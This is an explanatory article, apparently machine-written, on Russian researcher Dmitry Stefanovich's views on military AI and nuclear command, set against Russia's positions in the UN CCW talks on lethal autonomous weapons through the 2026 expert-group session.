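# Dmitry Stefanovich on lethal autonomous weapons and the UN talks in Geneva

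## Who is Dmitry Stefanovich, and what are the Geneva talks about?

Dmitry Stefanovich is a Russian researcher who writes about strategic weapons, arms control and military technology, including the growing autonomy of weapons. He is a research fellow at the Center for International Security of the Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO RAS), a state institute in Moscow under the Russian Academy of Sciences. A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, although states dispute the exact definition. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, and for most of that time they have disagreed about whether new international law is needed.

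Stefanovich's background is in the study of nuclear forces. No known article, interview or presentation of his deals with the Geneva talks. Readers can only infer his views on them from what he has said about related subjects, especially AI in nuclear command and the effect of new technology on the balance between the great powers.

### Career and subjects

According to *Dmitry Stefanovich*, a profile by PIR Center, a Moscow think tank that specialises in nuclear non-proliferation, Stefanovich graduated with honours from MEPhI, Russia's nuclear engineering university. His degree was in international relations, with a specialisation in international scientific and technical cooperation. In 2019 he was a visiting fellow at the University of Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy, in a programme on arms control and emerging technologies. In 2022 and 2023 he was on the first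 team of the P5 Young Professionals Network, named after the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

He is also an expert at the Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank that the Foreign Ministry helped found, and at the Valdai Discussion Club, best known abroad for the annual meeting at which Vladimir Putin speaks. He has sat on PIR Center's advisory board since 2022. PIR Center's profile *Stefanovich, Dmitry V* adds that he joined the Council for Foreign and Defense Policy, a Russian association of foreign-policy figures, in 2024, and that he and colleagues run Vatfor, a project on international security with its own Telegram channel.

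Neither profile mentions a diplomatic post or a seat on Russia's delegation in Geneva. The Foreign Ministry's statements at the talks are not evidence of what Stefanovich thinks, though his ties to these well-connected places might lead a reader to expect him to stay fairly close to the official line.

PIR Center's fuller profile of Stefanovich lists eight recent publications, all from 2020 to 2022, and none mentions autonomous weapons in its title. They cover subjects such as missile proliferation, rivalry and cooperation in space, nuclear postures in South Asia, and reconnaissance-strike systems. One is about the war in Ukraine and "special warheads", the Russian term for nuclear ones. Another looks back over thirty years of strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear powers have no incentive to strike first. Stefanovich has also written for the Russian International Affairs Council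 about cyber threats to nuclear weapons, a subject closer to software but still a nuclear one.

There is one hint of more contact with the UN. The European Leadership Network's *Dmitry Stefanovich*, a short profile by a London-based security network, mentions that he has contributed to events at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute in Geneva. Both bodies work on autonomous weapons, but also on missiles, space and nuclear risk, so his contributions are weak evidence that he addressed LAWS there.

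### The convention and its expert group

The CCW is a framework treaty. A government that joins accepts a short general text and at least two of the attached protocols, which contain the bans and restrictions. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. States could add a sixth on LAWS without reopening the others. It would be a legally binding instrument, which, unlike a declaration or a set of guidelines, obliges the states that join it to comply.

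The talks on LAWS began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and April 2016. PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024) recounts that the meetings' mandate required no particular outcome beyond a deeper understanding of the weapons. The third meeting recommended a more formal process, and in December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to consider the options, which ranged from prohibition through regulation to doing nothing further. The GGE has met since 2017.

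Any state party may take part in the GGE, and its "experts" are the diplomats, officers and government lawyers whom states send. An academic like Stefanovich can write for the delegates or speak at a side event, but he has no say in decisions unless his government puts him on its delegation. The Review Conference, which ranks above the GGE and meets about every five years, can set or change the group's mandate. The seventh met in November 2026.

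The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any state party can block one by objecting. A majority therefore cannot outvote Russia, the United States or India. Kommersant's *Россия не поддержала запрет на оружие с ИИ* (2026) reported that Russia's Foreign Ministry declined to support an immediate ban on autonomous weapons in October 2026. The consensus rule is needed to keep the big military powers in the talks. In the 1990s, the governments that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines gave up on getting one through the CCW and concluded a separate treaty in 1997, which Russia, China and the United States did not join.

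Part of the argument in Geneva concerns weapons that armies already own. Some missile-defence and sentry systems can detect and engage a target by themselves, and a loitering munition circles over an area until an operator or its own sensors find something to strike. Armies want more autonomy partly because combat is becoming too fast for human reactions. Opponents reply that a machine should never decide who dies, and that it would be very hard to hold anyone accountable for an unlawful killing that nobody foresaw. They also worry that governments will go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk, and that armed groups will get hold of the technology. PIR Center also questions the military case for autonomy, because many armed forces have been using modern communications to centralise their decisions, and a weapon that decides for itself when to attack goes against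 that trend.

Both camps appeal to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. It requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, and forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Commanders must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. States in the CCW broadly agree that these duties apply to LAWS as to any other weapon, but disagree about whether the existing rules are enough.

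The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the campaign for new rules. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, made it central to the debate with a series of papers from 2013 on, in which it argued that the law should require such control over each attack. The phrase is usually taken to mean that people must continue to understand and influence an attack enough to be responsible for it. Governments took to it partly because it is vague, and partly because it let them ask what people must do instead of exactly where automation ends and autonomy begins.

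### The nuclear blind spot

The CCW deals with conventional weapons. Vincent Boulanin, writing as a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), said in *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Stability* (2018) that this gives it a "major blind spot" on nuclear weapons and strategic stability. Stefanovich works mostly on those subjects, which is probably the simplest explanation for his silence about the GGE.

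Boulanin also helped to lead the workshop that is Stefanovich's earliest known engagement with autonomy. In an article on AI and nuclear weapons for the Russian International Affairs Council, Stefanovich mentions that "earlier this year" he took part in a workshop on machine learning and autonomy in systems related to nuclear forces, held by SIPRI and the Pathfinder Foundation, a Sri Lankan organisation. He does not give the year, but according to SIPRI (2020), the foundation co-hosted a workshop in Colombo on 25–26 February 2019. This fits his description and places the article in 2019, the year of his Hamburg fellowship.

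The Colombo meeting was the third in a series, after Stockholm and Beijing. According to SIPRI (2019), more than 30 academics, diplomats, lawyers, soldiers and engineers attended two days of presentations and scenario exercises focused on South Asia. They came from countries including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The organisers wanted them to see how machine learning and autonomy were changing the security of regions such as the Indian Ocean, and what confidence-building measures might keep states from miscalculating and escalating. SIPRI names only the three workshop leaders, so what Stefanovich contributed is unknown. The agenda fits his later writing, where the danger he describes is usually that nuclear powers misread each other. Delegates to the GGE spend far more time on the civilians a weapon might hit and who would be held responsible than on that danger.

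On 9 December 2021, Stefanovich came closer to the subject of the Geneva talks at a round table on autonomous weapons and military AI. The host was the Moscow regional delegation of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which covers Russia, Belarus and Moldova. The programme, the ICRC's *Автономные системы вооружений и военное применение искусственного интеллекта* (2021), lists him first among the expert speakers, with a talk called "Artificial intelligence and strategic weapons". Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, spoke on the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and Vadim Kozyulin of the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy spoke on the ethical question of human dignity.

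Another speaker, Ekaterina Lapikhina, covered the talks between states. A Foreign Ministry lawyer who belonged to the Russian delegation at CCW meetings and took part in the GGE, she spoke on "Interstate Dialogue on Artificial intelligence and Autonomous Weapon Systems". Even at an event about autonomous weapons, the organisers gave Stefanovich the strategic issues and a diplomat the Geneva talks. The programme includes only the title of his talk, which shows what the Red Cross thought he knew about but not which rules, if any, he favoured.

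### His comments in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 Russian news outlets twice asked Stefanovich about AI and weapons of mass destruction. The first time was in an interview with the state agency RIA Novosti, in a report from Beijing dated 23 September, *ИИ может упростить создание оружия массового уничтожения, заявил эксперт* (2026). He said AI and related systems could make such weapons easier to create, "if not sharply, then considerably". He pointed to the reports of Anthropic, the American AI company, which regularly include stories about non-state groups, and sometimes states, using AI to develop or improve missiles, drones and other means of attack. But he said AI cannot replace testing or a proper body of scientists and engineers, though it can make the process more efficient.

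These remarks are about who can build a weapon and how quickly. He did not discuss the separate question of whether the finished weapon picks its own targets.

His latest known comment on military AI came on 16 November. The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, had reported that Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping might agree on controls over AI in nuclear command if they met at the Asia-Pacific summit that month. Stefanovich did not believe the report. In Lenta.ru's *Целесообразность темы ИИ для встречи Трампа, Путина и Си Цзиньпина оценили* (2026), he said that China had never shown any interest in nuclear transparency and was even less interested in limiting the number of its warheads. He saw no point in the three leaders taking up the subject. He thought AI in the field of weapons of mass destruction was getting too much attention, and that working discussions on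 the relevant UN platforms were enough for now. He said that nobody was ready for serious transparency, and that with technology moving so fast, well-meaning slogans raised more questions than they settled.

The two comments are about different questions, though they can look inconsistent. In September he was talking about what AI does for a weapon's designers, and he treated its link to weapons of mass destruction as a real problem. In November, when he thought people were making too much of that link, he was talking about whether a summit could achieve anything on AI in weapons that the great powers already have. He doubted it mostly because he thought the governments would not show each other enough for a promise to mean much.

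Stefanovich may well have meant the General Assembly or some other body, rather than the GGE, when he referred to "the relevant UN platforms". He had been asked about critical weapons, nuclear ones first of all, and the CCW does not cover those. On the same day, Argumenty i Fakty's *МИД* (2026) reported that the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov saw no need for additional restrictions on autonomous weapons. Vorontsov was stating the ministry's position, which Stefanovich neither supported nor disputed in his comments to Lenta.ru.

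### What his views rest on

Comments of this kind are short, and a journalist has chosen both the question and the extract. Two articles under Stefanovich's own name are better evidence. One is the 2019 article on AI and nuclear weapons. The other is *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (Stefanovich, 2025), published in *Russia in Global Affairs*, a Moscow foreign-policy journal. It covers hypersonic missiles, AI and military space technology in about a dozen pages. It mentions lethal autonomous weapons by name and discusses "meaningful human control", mainly as something the United States wants in nuclear command.

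He does not mention the CCW or the GGE in either article. He comes closest in a 2019 passage, where he asks for "additions to the relevant international conventions" to deal with encounters between the autonomous systems of different states. He does not say which conventions he means, though the CCW would be an obvious candidate.

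## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and where does Stefanovich see human control failing?

Whether Stefanovich's worries about AI belong in the Geneva talks depends on what the delegates mean by an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says autonomous weapons "select and apply force to targets without human intervention" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper from June 2026. This definition depends only on the weapon's behaviour, not on its size or its designers' intentions.

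Russia's working definition is longer and mostly narrower. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia described a LAWS as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", meant for "carrying out combat and support missions without any involvement of the operator". Russia also said that a definition should not rest on functions alone, as the Red Cross's does.

Suppose soldiers launch a loitering munition over a stretch of road and set it to attack any tank that its sensors find. The Red Cross would call this an autonomous weapon because nobody chose the particular tank. Under Russia's wording it probably isn't one, because munitions are ordnance, which the definition excludes. The soldiers also chose the area and the type of target, so it would be hard to say that the operator had no involvement. If an operator watches the video feed and picks the tank, neither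 definition covers the drone. An unarmed robot that carries ammunition to the front without a driver falls outside the Red Cross definition because it doesn't apply force to anyone, but Russia's phrase "support missions" seems to cover it.

It is not entirely clear how much the term "ordnance" excludes, and the English text of the submission is an unofficial translation. In a working paper for the GGE, Russia (2018) gave a narrower list of exclusions from its definitions of autonomous systems: unguided munitions, munitions under an operator's control (by laser or wire, for example), mines and unexploded ordnance. None of these categories covers a loitering munition that finds a tank on its own.

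The GGE's definition has ended up closer to the Red Cross's. The draft definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covered a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. It still applied if an operator had set the target's parameters, so it included the tank-hunting drone. ICRC (2026) called a later version of this passage a "workable and principled definition" and urged states not to weaken it.

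On the last day of the talks, in September 2026, the group's chair explained how to read the final wording. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair said that what matters is what a system can do, and that the group had considered and not adopted proposals based on its purpose or primary function. The chair also separated two ways of using a weapon like the drone. Soldiers may send it against a particular formation they have identified themselves, or they may give it a class of targets and let it choose among them, which makes it a LAWS. The chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, so Russia did not block this wording. The wording is not binding, and Turkey put on record that it took the passage as purely descriptive.

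### The article of May 2019

"Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons" appeared on 6 May 2019, according to the reference list in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (2020), an article by Karasev, one of Stefanovich's colleagues at IMEMO. It came out about ten weeks after the Colombo workshop, and Stefanovich then reworked its argument into a chapter for the SIPRI volume from that workshop, Topychkanov's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020).

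Stefanovich takes his definition of military AI from the online encyclopaedia of the Strategic Missile Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. It describes a field of research into models, systems and devices that "imitate human intellectual activity", meaning perception and logical inference. The research covers knowledge-based systems, neural systems and heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to look for good solutions. The Missile Forces care most about decision support, intelligent weapons and expert systems. Decision support software analyses data and suggests options to a commander, who formally decides. An expert system stores the knowledge of a field, draws conclusions from it and explains how it reached them. Stefanovich thinks the definition is somewhat limited because it mostly describes "narrow" AI.

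Unlike the definitions in Geneva, this one doesn't depend on whether a person takes part. Under it, a program that plans deliveries of spare parts is military AI, and so is a missile that steers itself. Some of Stefanovich's examples are mundane. In 2018 Russian researchers published a neural network for predicting how much longer the Missile Forces' ageing equipment would last, which they had tested on air conditioners in a full-scale experiment.

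Because the category is so wide, he divides it in two, a division he calls "extremely important". The first group is AI that supports decisions at headquarters and helps to carry them out, and the second is AI that guides a weapon from on board. The SIPRI chapter separates them because they have different fail-safe controls and different measures against mistakes. He doesn't elaborate, but one difference is that a colonel who doubts a computer's assessment can ask for another before anybody acts, while a missile in flight has only the safeguards that its engineers gave it.

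### How people stay in the chain and lose control

Stefanovich is more afraid of what may happen at headquarters, where people are in charge, than of weapons with nobody in charge. Most public fear of military AI is about those weapons.

Stefanovich notes that the Russian military already uses elements of AI to support decisions about its strategic nuclear forces. He expects the early-warning system to be an important area for further use. There, software could estimate an attack's scale, its origin and the attacker's possible intent, then quickly draw up a response. Once retaliation began, other programs could help move forces out of the enemy's way and improve the strike plan.

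People are still involved at every stage, from assessing the situation to deciding and using the weapons. But officers may come to form their views "solely on the basis of a machine's conclusions". An officer who approves a launch then has nothing to check the computer against, even though the formal chain of command is unchanged. Stefanovich adds that hostile interference becomes more serious, because an enemy who corrupts the data, or the systems that prepare the decisions, also corrupts the officer's judgement.

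He calls this scenario "much more threatening", presumably than a fully automatic nuclear launch, which he discusses just before. The SIPRI chapter omits the comparison but adds that human analysis may be "inadvertently replaced". Control could pass to the machine without anyone deciding to hand it over, through habit or because there are only minutes to decide and the computer is usually right.

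The mechanism is plausible and is known as automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement or other evidence. But Stefanovich cites no experiment or incident in which officers behaved like this, and he doesn't estimate how likely it is. One could reasonably reverse his ranking of the two dangers, because an officer who relies too much on a computer may still reject an absurd result, while a fully automatic system has no person in place to do so.

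Karasev is more hopeful about the same technology. Russia's posture allows it to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land, and better analysis of sensor data could make a mistaken launch less likely. Expert systems could also ease the shortage of time by processing more information faster. But he warns that autonomy removes some human errors while introducing new ones in how the system receives and interprets data. He cites experiments in which tiny changes to an image radically altered what a recognition system identified in it. He also quotes two German researchers, Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, who think that when strategic stability is under threat "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing". Most of that slowness is lost when an officer merely confirms the computer's answer.

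Human control can also fail when operators misuse it, which Stefanovich does not discuss. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) describes how Russian forces in Ukraine have deliberately hunted civilians with drones steered through a fibre-optic cable. The operators can see what they are hitting and have full control until impact. Stefanovich's argument would not explain such attacks, because it is about officers who mean to judge properly and no longer can.

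### Is this about autonomous weapons at all?

A delegate in Geneva could fairly answer that Stefanovich has described a problem with computers at headquarters, and that the talks are about weapons. If a general orders a strike, a human has intervened, even if the general was badly informed. Early-warning software doesn't engage targets, so it falls outside the Red Cross, Russian and GGE definitions. The missiles in question are nuclear, so they also fall into the blind spot that Boulanin identified in the CCW.

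Stefanovich has not replied to this objection, but his later work contains the start of a reply. In his 2025 article, he keeps the division between onboard systems and decision support but says that the two can overlap, "especially in the case of drone swarms". He does not develop the point. In a swarm, the drones may pool their sensor data, rank the targets and divide them among themselves, while a person approves the plan. The same software then advises the person and guides the weapons, so it would be hard to write a rule that covers one function and leaves out the other.

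The GGE's draft of December 2025 touched on his concern. It required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and called on states to prevent or reduce automation bias as far as possible. It also called for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the system's choice of targets. But the draft covers only LAWS, so it does not apply when software draws up a list of targets and an officer approves each one for an ordinary air strike. In a footnote, Stefanovich cites Israel's use of the Lavender software to designate targets in Gaza as an example of people approving what an AI-assisted system suggests.

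Someone who shared his worry might go further and argue that approval without independent judgement shouldn't count as human intervention. That would bring a great many weapons under the rules. It would also be nearly impossible to verify, since the difference between a real decision and an unthinking approval depends mostly on what was in the officer's mind. Inspectors could more easily check whether the system lets an officer see how it reached its answer. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, which makes it weaker on this point.

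So the objection is mostly right about the law, but it doesn't affect Stefanovich's diagnosis. If he is correct, governments could ban every LAWS without reducing the danger he fears most.

### Perimeter, Avangard and Poseidon

His own examples are a good test of all these distinctions, because none of them is a drone hunting tanks.

Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, is a Soviet-built system for passing on the order to retaliate if an attack has cut off the leadership. Its signal rockets transmit launch commands to the missile forces. Stefanovich prefers to describe it as an additional circuit of nuclear command and control. He says a human always remains in the chain and autonomous launch is only a theoretical possibility. He also thinks Russia could fully automate the process, and in the SIPRI chapter he says elements of such automation may already be in place. If strategic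 stability deteriorated quickly, for instance because the United States put intermediate-range missiles in Europe, Moscow might again consider delegating launch authority to the system in advance.

By Stefanovich's own reasoning, having a human in Perimeter's launch chain should not be very reassuring. A crew on duty after a nuclear attack would presumably know little beyond what its instruments showed. He warns about that position a few lines later but doesn't connect it to the crew. The definitions don't help much either, because even a fully automatic Perimeter might fire missiles at targets that planners had chosen long before, and one could argue that such a system doesn't select targets.

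Avangard falls on the other side of Stefanovich's division. It is a glide vehicle that a ballistic missile carries up and releases, after which it manoeuvres through the atmosphere at hypersonic speed. Plasma builds up around it in flight and interferes with signals in both directions, so controllers on the ground can do little to steer it. He concludes that it needs intelligent guidance on board. That gives it a great deal of autonomy, but only in how it flies. If people chose the target before launch, Avangard is not an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross's definition, and as a warhead it would seem to be ordnance under Russia's.

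The choice of target may still depend heavily on software. Stefanovich considers targeting the most promising military use of machine learning at present, because software can recognise types of target in images, locate them precisely, find their weak points and help to distribute warheads among them. Although his two kinds of AI are organisationally separate, a mistake can pass from one to the other. An Avangard could fly exactly as designed towards something that a program had misidentified and an officer had approved with little scrutiny.

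Poseidon is an underwater drone. It is autonomous because signals may not reach it underwater, or an adversary may intercept them and learn where it is. The 2019 article lists three possible uses: delivering a megaton-class nuclear warhead, gathering information, and laying mines with high precision. The SIPRI chapter plays down the nuclear role and suggests that the drone may be used for the other two instead.

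Poseidon's classification changes with its job. As a scout it attacks nobody and falls outside the Red Cross definition, though Russia's "support missions" could well include it. Russia's 2018 paper also has a separate entry for autonomous undersea vehicles, which carry out a set programme without an operator's direct involvement. As a minelayer, Poseidon would lay mines, which the same paper excludes. With a nuclear warhead, it would be outside the CCW's scope. The chair's reading avoids some of these changes by classifying weapons by capability rather than purpose, but someone would still have to establish what a secret Russian drone can do.

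### Machines of rival states

Stefanovich says that AI in Poseidon would be useful in all three jobs but "very dangerous" if the drone got out of control or if several drones clashed with those of a potential adversary. He thinks one of the most important questions in the field is how autonomous combat systems "under different flags" behave towards each other, whatever the relations between their states and wherever the systems meet.

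His distinction between headquarters and weapon matters less here. A drone patrolling near a missile submarine might detect another country's drone and treat it as a threat. If each reacts to the other and one sinks, both may still have worked as designed. No officer would have relied too heavily on a screen, because the encounter would have ended before anyone on shore knew of it. The governments would then have to decide whether it was an accident or the start of an attack on their nuclear deterrent. In the SIPRI chapter, he notes that many countries are developing large underwater drones, and he wants research on how they may interact, because most nuclear powers depend heavily on submarines.

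IHL does little to address this case, because there may be no civilians for miles and attacking an enemy drone can be lawful in wartime. The GGE's 2025 draft has rules on how a state uses its own LAWS and is held accountable for them, but no clause on what happens when two states' systems meet. Raising this problem is probably Stefanovich's most distinctive contribution to the subject, and he asks for new international law to address it.

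### What he added in 2025

By the time of *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, Stefanovich expected advances in AI to lead to lethal autonomous weapons and to smarter control systems for the next generation of strike weapons. He wrote that autonomous combat systems on land, at sea, in the air and in space could reduce casualties, and that machine learning could improve decisions by speeding up the analysis of intelligence. He also thought that no technology is stabilising or destabilising in itself, since much depends on how states use it and how their rivals respond.

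He does see "significant ethical complications" in applying AI to lethal weapons, because it blurs human responsibility for the decision. This differs somewhat from the 2019 complaint, which was about the danger to the officer's judgement rather than the difficulty of saying who answers for the result. Both problems could easily occur together, since an officer who approved a computer's recommendation will probably hold the computer responsible.

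Stefanovich considers it "unrealistic" to abolish all autonomy in combat systems. He says states could be more open about what happens between the operator and the weapon in systems such as anti-ship missiles and air and missile defence, and about decision support in early warning. He finds it "rather cynical" of the United States to press its own idea of "meaningful human control" on others while its commanders say they want AI in nuclear command and while private companies such as Anduril build software that processes data from early-warning satellites.

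Stefanovich is less worried in this article than in the previous one about people's ability to cope. He expects people to gradually understand AI's limitations better as it spreads, and he thinks everyday use of language models and image generators is already helping. That may be true of a chatbot, whose users can often spot its mistakes. But the crew of an early-warning system sees hardly any real attacks to learn from, and years of correct readings could just as easily lead them to stop doubting it.

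## What does Russia argue in the talks, and how do Stefanovich's views compare?

Russia's position in Geneva has hardly changed since 2021, and its papers repeat whole sentences from earlier ones. Russia argues that existing international humanitarian law is enough for lethal autonomous weapons, that new restrictions would be premature, that each state should decide for itself how to keep its weapons under human control, and that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the right place to discuss these weapons.

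### Existing law

Russia argued in its 2021 working paper for the GGE, *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, that the restrictions of IHL apply to all weapons "without exception". On this view, a treaty on LAWS would add little. If a weapon cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, the law already forbids an army to send it into a town. If it kills unlawfully, the official who set its mission and ordered its use is responsible, and Russia expects that official to know how the weapon works.

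Russia also points to Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The British campaign group Article 36 is named after it. Russia told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that it would not mind a voluntary exchange of good practice on these reviews, but saw no need for a common procedure. It also noted that the article does not oblige states to publish the results. If a government does not publish them, outsiders cannot check whether it did the review properly.

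Supporters of new rules see a gap in accountability. The GGE's chair said they argue that IHL places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. Russia replies that the official who ordered the mission is accountable. That works well enough if the official could foresee roughly what the weapon would do. If not, a court would have to punish someone for a choice that nobody made, or punish no one.

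Russia repeats in all its papers from 2021 to 2025 that humanity, public conscience and human rights cannot be the "absolute and sole sufficient condition" for banning a weapon.

### Why Russia calls new restrictions premature

In 2021 Russia explicitly opposed both a legally binding instrument on LAWS and a moratorium. It now usually says that it sees no convincing reasons for new limits. Konstantin Vorontsov, deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, restated this position with the words "at the moment" on 16 November 2026, according to RT's *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026). His superior, Oleg Postnikov, was blunter in October, when Kommersant quoted him as rejecting the efforts of "radically minded states" to get an immediate ban. He added that Washington rejects restrictions too.

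Russia argues for waiting partly because states have no agreed legal definition of LAWS, and partly because the weapons might do some good. In 2024 it called it "common knowledge" that LAWS can outperform a human operator and make fewer mistakes. It attributed the operator's mistakes to his "mental or physical state, moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". The list is odd because it treats a soldier's conscience, like fatigue, as a source of error, when conscience may also lead him to refuse an unlawful order.

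The two reasons do not fit together very well. Russian delegates have often told the GGE that fully autonomous weapons do not exist yet, so it is hard to see how the weapons' advantages could be common knowledge.

The Lieber Institute reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in the war in Ukraine in 2025, and that civilian casualties from them rose by 120 per cent in a year. People steer most of these drones, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurately an autonomous weapon would choose targets. They are stronger evidence against the claim that faithful implementation of existing law will solve the problem, since Russia's own forces have been hunting civilians with weapons they fully control.

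### Human control on each state's terms

Russia says that a human operator "or the upper-level control system" must be able to change what a LAWS is doing and switch it off. The wording leaves open whether that control system could be automatic.

How to exercise control is, for Russia, up to each state, and it need not mean steering the weapon directly. The 2024 submission lists some suitable means:

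- limits on the types of target, and on the area, duration and scale of use;
- testing in realistic conditions, and trained operators;
- reliability and tolerance of faults;
- inspection of the production process, and of how components are sorted and disposed of.

Supporters of a treaty want to make much the same limits on targets and area compulsory. Factory inspection, by contrast, may prevent defects but gives nobody any influence over a particular attack. If a state may choose freely from such a list, it could satisfy Russia's standard with measures that have little to do with the decision to kill.

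Russia most dislikes the phrase "meaningful human control". Anna Nadibaidze, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark who has studied Russia's statements at the CCW, found that its delegates once thought the concept might be useful. By 2019 they were calling it subjective and open to abuse by states with narrow interests. The 2021 paper called it "generally not relevant to the law". In a 2025 submission on military AI, Russia also objected to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability", saying that all of these only politicise the discussion.

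Russia is right that the phrase does not come from existing treaties, but this is a weak objection because campaigners are proposing new law. Its complaint that the phrase is subjective is stronger. Two officers could easily disagree about whether ten seconds in front of a screen counts as meaningful, and a government could apply the word strictly to its rivals and loosely to itself.

### The forum, and the vote of November 2024

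Russia praises the GGE for balancing humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense interests" and for deciding by consensus. The General Assembly in New York decides by majority, so Russia cannot block its resolutions, though they do not bind states.

On 6 November 2024 Russia voted against a resolution on LAWS in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, as it had the year before. In separate votes on individual paragraphs, it opposed ten and abstained on the rest. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the delegate accused the sponsors of trying to undermine the GGE by opening a parallel discussion in New York. The delegate said the informal consultations they proposed there had no "added value" because the GGE already covered the legal, technical and military questions and was open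 to states outside the CCW.

The other reasons concerned the text. It switched between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems", which Russia thought might confuse the GGE's work on a definition. It emphasized the dangers of the weapons and left out their advantages. Russia also objected to the weight the text gave to human rights and ethics, and to "artificial deadlines".

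The complaint about terminology is fair, since dropping the word "lethal" could bring in weapons that only damage equipment. The argument about inclusiveness is weaker because states outside the CCW may attend the GGE but have no part in the consensus.

Russia does not treat the GGE as a place to write a treaty. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate hoped for a new mandate under which the group "should remain a forum for discussions", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. At the Review Conference two months later, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

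### The session of 31 August to 4 September 2026

The GGE's last session under its three-year mandate was supposed to settle the elements of a possible instrument. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition of campaign groups, 42 states had said a year earlier they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft.

On the final day it was unclear whether there would be any agreement. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that most countries at the meeting supported the draft, but that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The *Washington Post* later gave a fuller account, based on documents and three people familiar with the closed discussions. According to a summary of that account by the Indian news agency IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI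 safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text that day. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, almost twice the number many other countries had. The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had been told to leave.

According to the *Post*, the two delegations removed the following:

- the requirement that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner;
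- a provision on ethical considerations;
- a provision that humans should review targets identified by AI before an attack.

Neither government answered the newspaper's questions, but other evidence supports its account. Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs were gone. In its 2025 submission, Russia had also objected specifically to predictability and reliability, so the deletions fit its stated policy.

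Russia had held these views for years without getting the language removed from the draft. The new factor in 2026 was probably the American position. A senior diplomat told Reuters that it had hardened over the previous six months, and the United States had formally approached at least six countries for support.

Campaigners were angry about the result. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned of more harm to civilians and less accountability, but her organisation still considered the final text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. Under the text, human judgement and control are still necessary to comply with the law. The chair told the preparatory meeting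 that the text also requires people to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of a LAWS in different circumstances, which keeps part of the idea of predictability without using the word.

### Kozyulin's defence of the edits

Vadim Kozyulin, chief researcher at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, defended the changes in an interview with Lenta.ru in October. He said Russia and the United States had been trying to correct the document by removing value judgements and bringing it into line with IHL. In his account, some of the experts had tried to add provisions on human rights and ethics that diluted it. He said that of course "we value human dignity", but asked how the group could turn that into specific treaty provisions.

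Kozyulin has a point about ethics, because a clause requiring armies to consider ethics would be hard to apply, and a government could claim to have obeyed it whatever it did. His argument about the review of targets also has some merit. Under IHL, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, but IHL does not explicitly require a human to check each target a computer proposes.

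His defence is much weaker for predictability, because commanders cannot judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive unless they have a fair idea of what the weapon will do. Russia came close to saying this in 2021, when it wrote that limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, duration and area "could increase their predictability" and so promote compliance with IHL. Russia also puts reliability first on its list of ways to exercise control. It evidently accepts predictability and reliability as good engineering but does not want other states to hold it to them.

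These are Kozyulin's arguments and nobody should credit Stefanovich with them. He is not known to have commented on the session.

### Great-power identity or military interest?

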